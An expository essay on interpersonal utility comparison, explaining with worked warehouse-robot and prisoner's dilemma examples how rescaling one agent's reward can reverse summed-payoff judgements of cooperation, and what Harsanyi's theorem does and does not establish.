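# Interpersonal utility comparison and reward scaling when cooperation is judged by summed payoffs

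## Utility, reward and the arbitrariness of their units

Interpersonal utility comparison means comparing the size of one agent's gains and losses with the size of another's. Economists and philosophers need such comparisons to rank outcomes that help some people and hurt others. One method, which Jeremy Bentham pioneered in the eighteenth century, is to add up everyone's utility and prefer the outcome with the largest total. Similarly, researchers who put several artificial agents into one environment often add up the agents' rewards and treat the total as a measure of cooperation. But an agent's preferences do not determine the unit of its utility. Changing one agent's unit leaves its preferences the same but can change which outcome has the largest total.

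### What preferences determine

In this literature, an agent is anything with preferences over outcomes, such as a person, a firm or a robot. A utility function represents those preferences by giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose x is an agent's best outcome, z its worst, and y something in between. Any numbers that decrease from x to y to z represent this ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how much the agent prefers x to y.

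John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained such a measure by considering lotteries, which are options that yield each outcome with a known probability. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z, and must choose between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. It takes the lottery when p is close to 1, takes y when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.7, then setting u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0 gives u(y) = 0.7. In 1947 they proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity). There is always a probability, like the 0.7 above, at which it is indifferent (continuity). Mixing two lotteries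 with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse its preference between them (independence).

The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If the expected value of another function u′ represents the same preferences, the agent is still indifferent at 0.7, so u′(y) = 0.7·u′(x) + 0.3·u′(z). With a = u′(x) − u′(z) and b = u′(z), this becomes u′(y) = 0.7a + b. The same argument applies to every other outcome, so u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive because the agent prefers x to z. Conversely, every function of this form with a > 0 represents the same preferences, because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b, which keeps the lotteries in the same order. Such a change is called a positive affine transformation. It preserves the ratio between any two of the agent's own gains, so the step from z to y is 0.7 of the step from z to x whatever the values of a and b.

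Temperature scales have the same freedom. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32, and both the zero and the size of the degree are conventions. Adding quantities measured on different scales requires a way to convert between them. Anyone with two differently marked thermometers can find the conversion by putting both in the same water, once when it freezes and once when it boils. Luce and Raiffa, in a 1957 book quoted at the head of *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026), remarked that for two people there seems to be no "outside thing" for both to measure. Two agents can rank the same outcome, but while both thermometers register the water's single temperature, an outcome may matter a great deal to one agent and very little to another, and nobody has yet measured how much it matters to each on a common scale.

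### Rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) set out in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the actions together determine the next state of the environment and each agent's reward, which is given by its own reward function. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The return of agent i is the total of its rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The collective return is the sum of all the agents' returns.

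An agent that maximises its expected return is maximising expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, with the return as its utility. Like any such utility, the return can be multiplied by a positive constant without changing the agent's preferences.

As an example, a robot forklift and a robot floor sweeper share a warehouse with one narrow aisle. The forklift earns 1 point for each pallet it delivers, and the sweeper earns 1 point for each bay it cleans. An episode is one shift, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). There are three joint policies: the forklift has priority in the aisle, the sweeper has priority, or neither gives way and they block each other.

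| Joint policy | Forklift's return | Sweeper's return | Collective return | Collective return with the sweeper's reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift has priority | 8 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Sweeper has priority | 3 | 6 | 9 | 63 |
| Neither gives way | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Both priority rules are Pareto efficient, but mutual blocking is not, because either rule would give both robots more. Choosing between the two priority rules requires a social welfare function, which turns the agents' utilities into a single number or a single ranking of outcomes. Summing the utilities is one such function. Another, maximin, ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off agent.

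The plain sum favours giving the forklift priority, 10 to 9. If the sweeper's designer had awarded 1 point per square metre instead of per bay, with ten square metres to the bay, the sum would favour giving the sweeper priority, 63 to 28. The sweeper would still have the same preferences and accept the same gambles. Designers choose such units for convenience. If one agent gets 10 for a success and another gets 1, those two numbers alone don't show whose gain is larger.

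The units of a robot's reward are arbitrary, like those of a person's utility, even though the robot's reward function is written in code with definite numbers. Multiplying all of those numbers by 10 gives an agent with the same preferences, so their size is no evidence of how much is at stake for the robot.

The difficulty does not arise in the setting that Rădulescu and colleagues call cooperative, where all agents have the same reward function and the collective return is that shared return times the number of agents. It does arise in their mixed setting, where the reward functions may differ in any way, and in competitive games. In a zero-sum game, one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's, so every outcome has a total of 0. Doubling the first player's payoffs does not change how either should play, but the total then equals the first player's original payoff, so a planner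 who maximised the total would want that player to win.

### Adding a constant and multiplying by one

If each agent's utility uᵢ is replaced by aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with every aᵢ positive, the total becomes Σaᵢuᵢ + Σbᵢ. The term Σbᵢ is the same for every joint policy, so it cannot change their ranking. For example, a flat bonus of 100 per shift for the sweeper changes the three totals in the table to 110, 109 and 103, which keeps them in the same order. If all the aᵢ are equal, Σaᵢuᵢ is the old sum times a positive number, so the ranking is again unchanged. Only unequal multipliers can change the ranking, because they turn the sum into a weighted sum in which the designer's choice of unit for each agent acts as a weight on that agent's interests.

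Designers usually add constants to the reward at each step rather than to the return. The two are equivalent if all episodes have the same length. But if the forklift's shift ends with its last pallet, a bonus of 1 per step rewards it for working slowly, which changes its preferences.

### Comparing levels, comparing differences, or comparing nothing

Comparing utilities between agents can mean comparing levels or comparing differences. We compare levels when we say that, with the forklift in front, the forklift is better off than the sweeper. We compare differences when we say that the forklift gains more from having priority than the sweeper loses. Someone can accept one kind of comparison and reject the other, or reject both and allow only statements about a single agent.

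The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes this exact by asking which rewritings of the numbers preserve all the information in them:

- With no comparability, each agent's utility may undergo its own positive affine transformation, aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ.
- With unit comparability, the multiplier a must be the same for everyone while the constants bᵢ may differ, so that gains are comparable across agents and levels are not.
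- With level comparability, all utilities may undergo any increasing transformation, even one that bends the scale, provided that it is the same one for all.

A social welfare function respects an assumption if every permitted rewriting leaves its ranking of outcomes alone.

Unit comparability is enough for ranking outcomes by their sum, as the algebra above shows, but level comparability is not. Taking base-2 logarithms of all the returns in the table preserves every statement about who is better off than whom, yet it reverses the ranking by sum. The forklift-first returns of 8 and 2 become 3 and 1, which total 4, while the sweeper-first returns of 3 and 6 become about 1.58 and 2.58, which total about 4.17. Maximin favours sweeper-first both before and after the change, since the worse-off robot does better under it in both cases. Unit comparability, however, is not enough for maximin. Adding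 10 to all the sweeper's returns makes the lowest return 8 under forklift-first and 3 under sweeper-first, so maximin now favours forklift-first.

### From Jevons to Sen

Before anyone had written down the axioms of utility theory, the English economist William Stanley Jevons (1879) wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. If the ratio was the same for every feeling, he wrote, "we should never be able to discover the difference". In modern terms, multiplying a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change the choices it produces. Jevons did not think that this damaged economics, because in his theory each person weighs their motives only against their own other motives.

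It did undermine the utilitarian economists who followed Bentham and compared gains across people. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts how Lionel Robbins and others, influenced by logical positivism, persuaded economists in the 1930s that such comparisons had no scientific basis. The sentence Sen quotes from Robbins's 1938 paper repeats one by Jevons nearly word for word, but Jevons wrote that no common denominator of feeling "seems to be possible", and the later version has "is possible". From the 1940s, welfare economists fell back on the Pareto criterion, which needs no comparison between people and so cannot settle any question in which one person's gain is another's loss.

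In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a way to combine individual preferences into a social ranking without comparing one person's utility with another's. He held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024), so his social welfare functions used only each person's ranking of the options. He required that a method produce a consistent ranking for any set of individual preferences, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only how people rank those two, and let no one person dictate the result. Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. A few years later John Harsanyi held that utilities can be meaningfully compared between people and argued for weighted sums of them.

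Amartya Sen's 1970 book located the source of Arrow's impossibility result. Sen let the aggregation method use full utility functions, then varied how much of their content counted as meaningful. Adding strength of preference did not remove the impossibility by itself, and *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains why. If the ranking of two options may depend only on those two, the method can use only the difference between each agent's utilities for them. Each agent's utility can be multiplied by any positive number, so the size of that difference is arbitrary. Only its sign is meaningful, and the sign shows only which option the agent prefers, which Arrow's method already took into account.

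If utilities can be compared between people, some methods satisfy all the conditions. Roberts reports that when differences are comparable but levels are not, the admissible methods are weighted sums, and requiring that everyone be treated alike leaves only the unweighted sum. When only levels are comparable, the same requirement plus a mild concern for the worse off leads to maximin. The choice of welfare function therefore depends mostly on which comparisons are assumed to be possible. Sen's framework takes that assumption as an input, though, and Fleurbaey and Hammond, whom Caradonna and Raines cite, consider it a serious defect that nothing in the framework explains what the comparisons mean.

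### Welfare sums in cooperative AI

Research on cooperation among artificial agents borrowed the vocabulary of welfare economics. Its founding agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), described the field as AI research that helps individuals, humans and machines, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". It also described a planner's perspective, which aims at some notion of social welfare for a whole population. Neither description requires summing payoffs. A footnote defines cooperation by the Pareto criterion, under which agents cooperate when they act in a way that is better for them all than something else they might have done. To count how often players share an interest in simple two-player games, Dafoe and colleagues first replace payoffs with ranks, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's units. In the warehouse, mutual blocking is a failure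 to cooperate under their definition at every reward scale, but the definition doesn't determine who should go first.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's page on the paper. The foundation, which started with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, wants to fund capabilities "that lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments", and says that these capabilities still need to be fully defined. Social welfare can increase even when some agents end up worse off, and researchers have to commit to a formula to measure the increase.

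Cooperation is often judged by the sum or average of the agents' payoffs. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) describes a fully cooperative policy as one that maximises a welfare function giving each agent equal weight. The simplest example is V₁ + V₂, the sum of two agents' expected returns. This sum weights the agents equally only if a unit of V₁ is worth as much as a unit of V₂. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) consider a family of welfare functions, from maximin to the average, and the choice among them depends on how the utilities can be compared. They have people report utilities between fixed bounds, but point out that this does not make the reports comparable. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a study of people who each act through an AI agent, mostly uses average utility, which ranks outcomes as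 the sum does when the number of agents is fixed. The paper acknowledges having neither precise access to utility nor knowledge of the right way to aggregate it, and defends the average as "a good starting place for analysis".

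## Testing whether a judgement of cooperation depends on reward scales

When agents prefer different joint policies, the choice of reward scales can decide which policy has the larger total. Rescaling one agent's rewards by about 10% reverses some of these rankings, while others stay the same even after rescaling by a factor of ten. Each agent's return under each policy is enough to calculate how much rescaling would reverse the ranking.

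### Rescaling the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of failed cooperation. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Yet both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

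Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by a positive number k leaves Row's preferences as they were, but it changes the totals.

| Outcome | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Total | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3k, 3 | 3k + 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Only Row defects | 5k, 0 | 5k | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | k, 1 | k + 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

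If Row alone defects, the total payoff is higher than under mutual cooperation when 5k > 3k + 3, or k > 1.5. If Column alone defects, it is higher when 5 > 3k + 3, or k < 2/3. Mutual cooperation therefore maximises the sum only if one of Row's original points is worth between 2/3 and 1.5 of Column's. At k = 2, judging cooperation by total payoff makes Row's exploitation of Column the most cooperative outcome.

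In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann writes that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. He also trains a planning agent that gives two learners extra rewards and penalties to raise the sum of their original rewards. In his symmetric games, this leads the learners to cooperate. Doubling Row's payoffs in the game above would make that sum highest when Column cooperates and Row defects, so the same planning objective would favour that outcome.

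The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the inequalities defining the dilemma compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma at every k. Mutual cooperation also remains better for both players than taking turns as the only defector, which gives them 2.5k and 2.5 on average instead of 3k and 3.

Whether some scale gives mutual cooperation the largest total also doesn't depend on k. A player's temptation is its gain from defecting on a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2 here), and its exposure is its loss from being the only cooperator (3 − 0 = 3). Mutual cooperation has a larger total than Row's lone defection if k times Row's temptation is less than Column's exposure, and a larger total than Column's lone defection if k times Row's exposure is more than Column's temptation. Some value of k satisfies both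 conditions exactly when the product of the two temptations is smaller than the product of the two exposures, as it is here (4 < 9). Rescaling Row's payoffs multiplies both products by k, so it doesn't change which is smaller.

The Encyclopedia gives this product condition (allowing equality) as the test of whether mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient when players may randomise. If a lone defector got 8 instead of 5, the products would be 25 and 9, and mutual cooperation would not have the largest total at any k. Both players could then average more than 3. They would average 3.25 each if each defected independently with probability 1/4, and 4 each if they tossed a shared coin to decide who defects.

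### Ranking two agents

Changing the scale of one reward can also reverse an evaluator's ranking of agents by the totals they bring about. Suppose that two controllers, A and B, each direct the same pair of robots. Under A the robots' returns are 10 and 1, and under B they are 1 and 9. The totals are 11 and 10, so A ranks first. If the evaluator instead gives the second robot 2 points for each success rather than 1, the totals become 12 and 19 and B ranks first, even though neither controller has changed its behaviour.

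A multiplier much smaller than 2 would also have made B win. If the second robot's return is multiplied by m, A totals 10 + m and B totals 1 + 9m, so B wins whenever m is above 1.125. B's lead of 7 after the doubling doesn't make its win more secure than A's win by 1 was, because the size of the lead also depends on the units.

### Why the equilibria do not change

Recomputing the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma after changing k gives the same result. A player's best responses are the strategies, possibly randomised, that give it the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response. Multiplying a player's payoffs by k multiplies the expected payoff of each of its strategies by k, so its best responses stay the same and mutual defection is the only equilibrium at every k.

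Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, asked which other changes to payoffs always have this property. They fix the number of players (at least two) and give each player a finite list of at least two strategies. For each player and each combination of strategies, a transformation then supplies a function that turns the player's old payoff into a new one. The function can be of any kind, even one with sudden jumps, but its only input is that player's payoff for that combination. Tewolde and Conitzer call transformations of this kind separable. They prove that the following statements about a separable transformation are equivalent:

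- It leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged in every game of the given size.
- It leaves every player's best responses unchanged in every game of the given size.
- It is a positive affine transformation, uᵢ′(s) = αᵢuᵢ(s) + cᵢ(s₋ᵢ), where αᵢ is positive, s is the combination of strategies, and s₋ᵢ is the part of it that the other players choose.

Textbooks already showed that positive affine transformations preserve best responses and equilibria. Tewolde and Conitzer proved the converse. Their proof starts with a game in which every player gets the same payoff whatever happens, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. A transformation can preserve all of those equilibria only if its functions do not depend on the player's own choice. Further games show that the functions must be increasing and must turn equal steps in the old payoff into equal steps in the new one, which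 means their graphs must be straight lines.

The condition must hold for "every game" because many other changes preserve the equilibria of one particular game. One of the paper's examples starts from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Lowering Column's payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 1 leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium, although Column would now rather cooperate if Row does. Separability is also needed, because a procedure could use the whole payoff table to identify strategies that are always worse than some alternative and lower their payoffs further. This would preserve the equilibria of every game without being affine.

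Changes of unit are therefore among the few separable changes that never alter any game's equilibria. Adding the constants in the theorem is another. Unlike the constants in a change of utility scale, these can vary with what the other players do. Suppose that Row, in the original dilemma, gets 3 extra points whenever Column defects. Row has no control over this bonus, so its best responses stay the same. But the total payoff when only Column defects rises from 5 to 8, which is more than the 6 for mutual cooperation. Row also now gets 4 from mutual defection and only 3 from mutual cooperation, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Two games with the same equilibria can thus differ in whether there is anything to gain from cooperating.

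Tewolde and Conitzer note that one can check whether two payoff tables are related by a positive affine transformation by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. A researcher with two versions of an environment can run this check and then see whether the constants are the same for every outcome. If they are, each agent has the same preferences in both versions.

### Ratios of totals

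Researchers often use the price of anarchy to measure how much selfish behaviour lowers the total payoff. For payoffs, it is the largest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 6/2 = 3 when k = 1, 10/3 ≈ 3.3 when k = 2, and 50/11 ≈ 4.5 when k = 10, although the players defect in all three cases.

Adding a constant to the payoffs also changes ratios, but it does not change a ranking by sum. Giving both players 10 extra points in every outcome changes the price of anarchy at k = 1 from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from traffic, in which drivers must use an access road before they choose between two routes. A longer delay on the access road does not affect their choice, but it adds the same amount to the total delay at the equilibrium and at the optimum, which brings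 the ratio closer to 1. An analyst could therefore make the network look almost perfectly efficient by including a long enough access road.

Shilov and colleagues remove the constants by measuring each traveller's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which the traveller would stay at home. They choose a welfare function that suits the comparisons between travellers they are willing to assume. In an example with two travellers, they compare a toll of 4 on a congestible road with no toll, using a ratio that rises with inefficiency. The toll raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when welfare is the sum of savings. It lowers the ratio from 1.134 to 1.057 when welfare is the product of savings, a comparison that does not depend on either traveller's unit. When welfare is the saving of the worse-off traveller, the ratio is 1.143 with or without the toll.

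Similar disagreements appeared in a model of Zurich's road network with 14,178 trips and three groups of travellers. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre made traffic substantially more efficient by the sum, but not by the other two measures. These experiments vary the welfare function, not the units, so they do not show how large a change of unit would be needed to reverse the verdict on a toll. They do show that the assumption about comparability can decide whether a policy looks like an improvement. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) discusses the same assumption for energy grids, water distribution and bandwidth, where engineers also add up agents' costs as if they were comparable.

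Some measures are robust to changes of scale only if every player's scale changes by the same factor. Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest fraction of the total payoff that one would have to offer each player, on top of its own payoff, to make an outcome with the largest total an equilibrium. They report that positive linear transformations of the payoffs do not affect this level. That is true if all players share the same multiplier, but not if their multipliers differ. In the prisoner's dilemma with k = 1, a player who leaves mutual cooperation gains 2 points and lowers the total by 1, so the bonus has to be 2 times the total. With k = 2, the total is largest when only Row defects. Column would gain 1 point by defecting too, and the total would fall from 10 to 3, so a bonus of 1/7 of the total is enough. Changing Row's unit therefore lowers the selfishness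 level from 2 to 1/7.

Another approach measures cooperation against a baseline. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) argues that existing formal definitions of cooperation lead to wrong conclusions. It proposes comparing what an agent brought about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in a similar situation. Subtracting a baseline cancels any constant added to the rewards but not a multiplier, so if the comparison adds up effects on several agents, it still needs a common unit for them.

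### The range of weights over which a verdict holds

Let dᵢ be agent i's return under policy a minus its return under policy b. If wᵢ is the weight on agent i's return, a has the larger weighted total exactly when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0.

With two agents, only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = m. Suppose the first agent does better under a and the second does better under b. Then a has the larger weighted total when d₁ + m·d₂ > 0, that is, when m < d₁/|d₂|. In the warehouse from the previous section, giving priority to the forklift instead of the sweeper raises the forklift's score by 5 points and lowers the sweeper's by 4. Forklift-first has the larger total when m is below 5/4. The two rules tie if the sweeper's points are worth 25% more than the plain sum assumes, and sweeper-first has the larger total if they are worth more than that.

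The threshold's meaning does not depend on the units used for the rewards. One of the forklift's points stands for a pallet delivered and one of the sweeper's for a bay cleaned, so forklift-first wins if cleaning a bay is worth less than delivering 1.25 pallets. If the sweeper earned its points per square metre, the change of unit that reversed the plain sum in the previous section, the differences would be 5 and −40 and the threshold would be 0.125. Each sweeper point would then stand for a tenth of a bay, so forklift-first would win if cleaning a tenth of a bay were worth less than delivering 0.125 pallets, which is the same condition as before.

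When there are more than two policies, a policy must have a higher summed payoff than each of the others, and each comparison can put a limit on m. With two agents, the values of m that satisfy all the limits form a single interval, if there are any. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest sum when m is between 2/3 and 1.5, and each player's lone defection sets one of these limits. Mutual defection sets no limit because it is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

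With many agents, a full description of the range of relative weights may be hard to read. A simpler measure is the size of the error in the units that would leave the verdict unchanged. Let G be the total gain of the agents who do better under policy a, and L the total loss of those who do worse. Suppose each agent's unit could be wrong by a factor of up to c in either direction. In the worst case for a, all the gains are overstated by c and all the losses are understated by c. Policy a still has the higher sum if G/c > cL, or equivalently c² < G/L. If the gains are four times the losses, the verdict holds for any errors smaller than a factor of 2. In the warehouse, G/L is 1.25, so the verdict is certain to hold only if the error in each unit is less than about 12%.

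### Pareto efficiency and weighted sums

Someone who is free to choose the units can give the largest total to a wide range of outcomes, but not to every Pareto efficient one. For example, a third controller, C, might give the two robots returns of 5 and 4. Of the three controllers, A is the best for the first robot and B is the best for the second, but neither is at least as good as C for both, so C is Pareto efficient. C never has the largest total, however, because it beats A only if m is above 5/3 and beats B only if m is below 4/5.

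This changes if lotteries are allowed. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives expected returns of 5.5 and 5, which are better for both robots than C. So C is no longer Pareto efficient, which explains why it doesn't come first at any scale. On a graph with one robot's expected return on each axis, lotteries fill in the straight lines between the outcomes and the area they enclose, so the resulting set is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Through any point on the outer edge of a convex set, there is a straight line with the whole set on one side, and the line's slope gives weights for which that point has the largest weighted sum. The lottery has to be joint, like the shared coin in the prisoner's dilemma, because independent randomising does not generally fill in all the dents.

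*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the set of attainable utilities is closed (it contains its own boundary) and convex, every Pareto efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum in which no weight is negative. Some of the weights may have to be zero, but no change of unit can give an agent a weight of zero. For example, if two agents can reach any pair of utilities with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, the point (1, 0) is Pareto efficient, but it maximises a weighted sum only if the second agent's weight is zero. Zero weights can also select wasteful outcomes, since a sum that ignores an agent doesn't fall when that agent loses something and no one gains. If all the weights are positive, any outcome that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto efficient, because making one agent better off without making another worse off would raise the sum.

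Che and colleagues also identify cases in which positive weights are always enough, such as any finite list of joint policies together with all the lotteries over them, because the attainable set then has flat sides and corners instead of curves. In these cases, an outcome is Pareto efficient if and only if some choice of units gives it the largest total. So if a policy maximises the collective return in some set of units, we can conclude from this only that it is Pareto efficient.

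Che and colleagues mention that economists have sometimes used this connection to defend utilitarianism against the objection that utilities are hard to compare. It is a weak defence of the plain sum, because every Pareto efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum for some weights, so wanting efficiency is no reason to choose equal weights. Harsanyi's theorem gives a separate argument for weighted sums, based on how a society should choose between lotteries.

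### Reporting the range

One policy dominates another if it gives at least one agent more and no agent less. The dominant policy has the larger total at every scale, because none of the differences dᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. If even one agent does worse, a large enough weight on that agent gives the other policy the larger total. So only dominance lets us rank one policy above another without an assumption about scale. Dominance also applies to lotteries, so we can use it to rule out controller C without comparing the robots' units.

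This suggests a procedure for judging cooperation by totals:

1. Report each agent's return separately, and say in words what earns it one point. A benchmark that publishes only the total prevents its readers from carrying out the remaining steps.
2. Look for dominance, including dominance by a lottery if the agents could use one. Report these verdicts without any reference to scale.
3. For every other comparison, calculate the relative weight at which the verdict reverses, and express it as an exchange rate between the things that earn points. If the returns are averages over a limited number of episodes, give the uncertainty in this rate as well. It can be large when one of the differences is close to zero.
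4. Compare the range with whatever is known about the value of each agent's gains. If all the plausible exchange rates fall inside it, the verdict stands. If some fall outside, the total does not settle which policy is better. Normalising the returns would produce a definite answer, but only by selecting one exchange rate, which would then need a justification of its own.

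## What Harsanyi's theorem proves and what it leaves open

When lotteries are allowed, every Pareto efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, but different outcomes may need different weights. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the stronger result that a society that ranks lotteries consistently and respects unanimous preferences must rank them all by one weighted sum of its members' utilities. Researchers often cite this theorem as a reason to add up payoffs. It supports adding, but its premises allow any positive weights, so it can't show that the unweighted sum is the right one.

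### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries whose probabilities they all accept. "Society" also ranks the lotteries. As Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, explains, Harsanyi thought of this ranking as some individual's ethical judgement, which can differ from that individual's own preferences. There are three premises:

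- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference).

Let u₁, …, uₙ be utility functions for the n people and W a utility function for society. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

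Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, so a spiteful planner who always prefers the lottery with the smaller total satisfies all three premises. The strong Pareto premise excludes this planner by requiring society to rank one lottery at least as high as another if everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it. All the weights can then be positive. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) reports that Harsanyi's proof used Pareto indifference, but that he suggested the stronger premise in a footnote.

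Every rule other than a weighted sum violates at least one of the premises, which excludes many familiar welfare functions. Controllers A, B and C from the previous section gave two robots returns of (10, 1), (1, 9) and (5, 4). Suppose a planner values each outcome by the return of the worse-off robot and ranks lotteries by the expected value of that number. The planner then prefers C, which scores 4, to a fair coin toss between A and B, which scores 1. But both robots do better on average with the toss, which gives them expected returns of 5.5 and 5. The planner could respect their unanimous preference by ranking lotteries by the lower of the two robots' expected returns instead. That rule gives A and B a score of 1 each and the toss a score of 5, which violates the independence axiom, because the axiom implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either of them.

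### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility is 0 for a coconut, 1 for a banana and something in between for an apple. Bob's scale has the same endpoints, with a strawberry in between. Society's utility is 0 when both get coconuts. Now consider two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
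|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Toss 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Society maximises expected utility, so

½W(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry).

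Doubling both sides shows that the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is the sum of one term for Ann and one for Bob. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society must rank Ann's lotteries as she does, so her term is a fixed multiple of her utility. Bob's term is a fixed multiple of his utility for the same reason, so W is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

We can also picture this on a graph with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, where each lottery is a point. By Pareto indifference, lotteries at the same point have the same social utility. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, and social utility changes at a constant rate along that line. Each set of lotteries that society ranks equally therefore lies on a straight line, and these lines are parallel, with a slope that gives the ratio of the weights.

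Hosoya uses linear algebra to prove the theorem for any number of people. With m possible outcomes, each utility function is a row of m numbers, and a shift of probability between outcomes is a list of m changes that add up to zero. If a shift leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged, Pareto indifference implies that it leaves society's unchanged too. Society's row is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' rows plus a constant. The weights are unique only if no person's row is such a combination of the others. For example, if Ann and Bob have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 give the same W as weights of 2 and 0.

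### Why the weights stay open

Suppose society ranks lotteries by W = 2u_A + 3u_B, where u_A is Ann's utility and u_B is Bob's. We can replace u_B with v_B = 2u_B, which represents the same preferences, and write W = 2u_A + 1.5v_B. Bob's weight is halved, but W has the same value for every lottery, so society's ranking is the same. We could also choose units in which Ann's utility is 2u_A and Bob's is 3u_B, and W would then be their plain sum. Every ranking with positive weights is a plain sum in some units, so we can't tell how a society weighs Ann against Bob just from knowing that it maximises the sum of utilities.

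Harsanyi's premises allow any positive weights, even when the units are fixed in advance. Two planners in the warehouse who disagree about whether a clean bay is worth more than 1.25 pallets will choose different priority rules, yet both can satisfy all the premises.

The theorem does require a planner to keep to one exchange rate. Suppose a planner values a bay at one pallet and accepts a change that gains five pallets and loses four bays. Later, the planner values a bay at two pallets and accepts a change that loses seven pallets and gains four bays. Together, the two changes lose two pallets and leave the number of bays unchanged.

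Equal weights need a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Choose units in which society's utility is u_A + u_B, and consider two levels, low and high. Having Ann at the low level and Bob at the high level is as good as the reverse, so

u_A(low) + u_B(high) = u_A(high) + u_B(low).

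Rearranging shows that the step from low to high adds the same amount to Ann's utility as to Bob's. But we can apply the principle only if we know when Ann and Bob are at the same level. Two such matches fix the conversion between their scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for two thermometers. Harsanyi's premises provide no matches. Economists have since proposed axioms that set each person's weight from the range of their utility function, and Caradonna and Raines have proposed a theory of the common unit. Both approaches add assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem.

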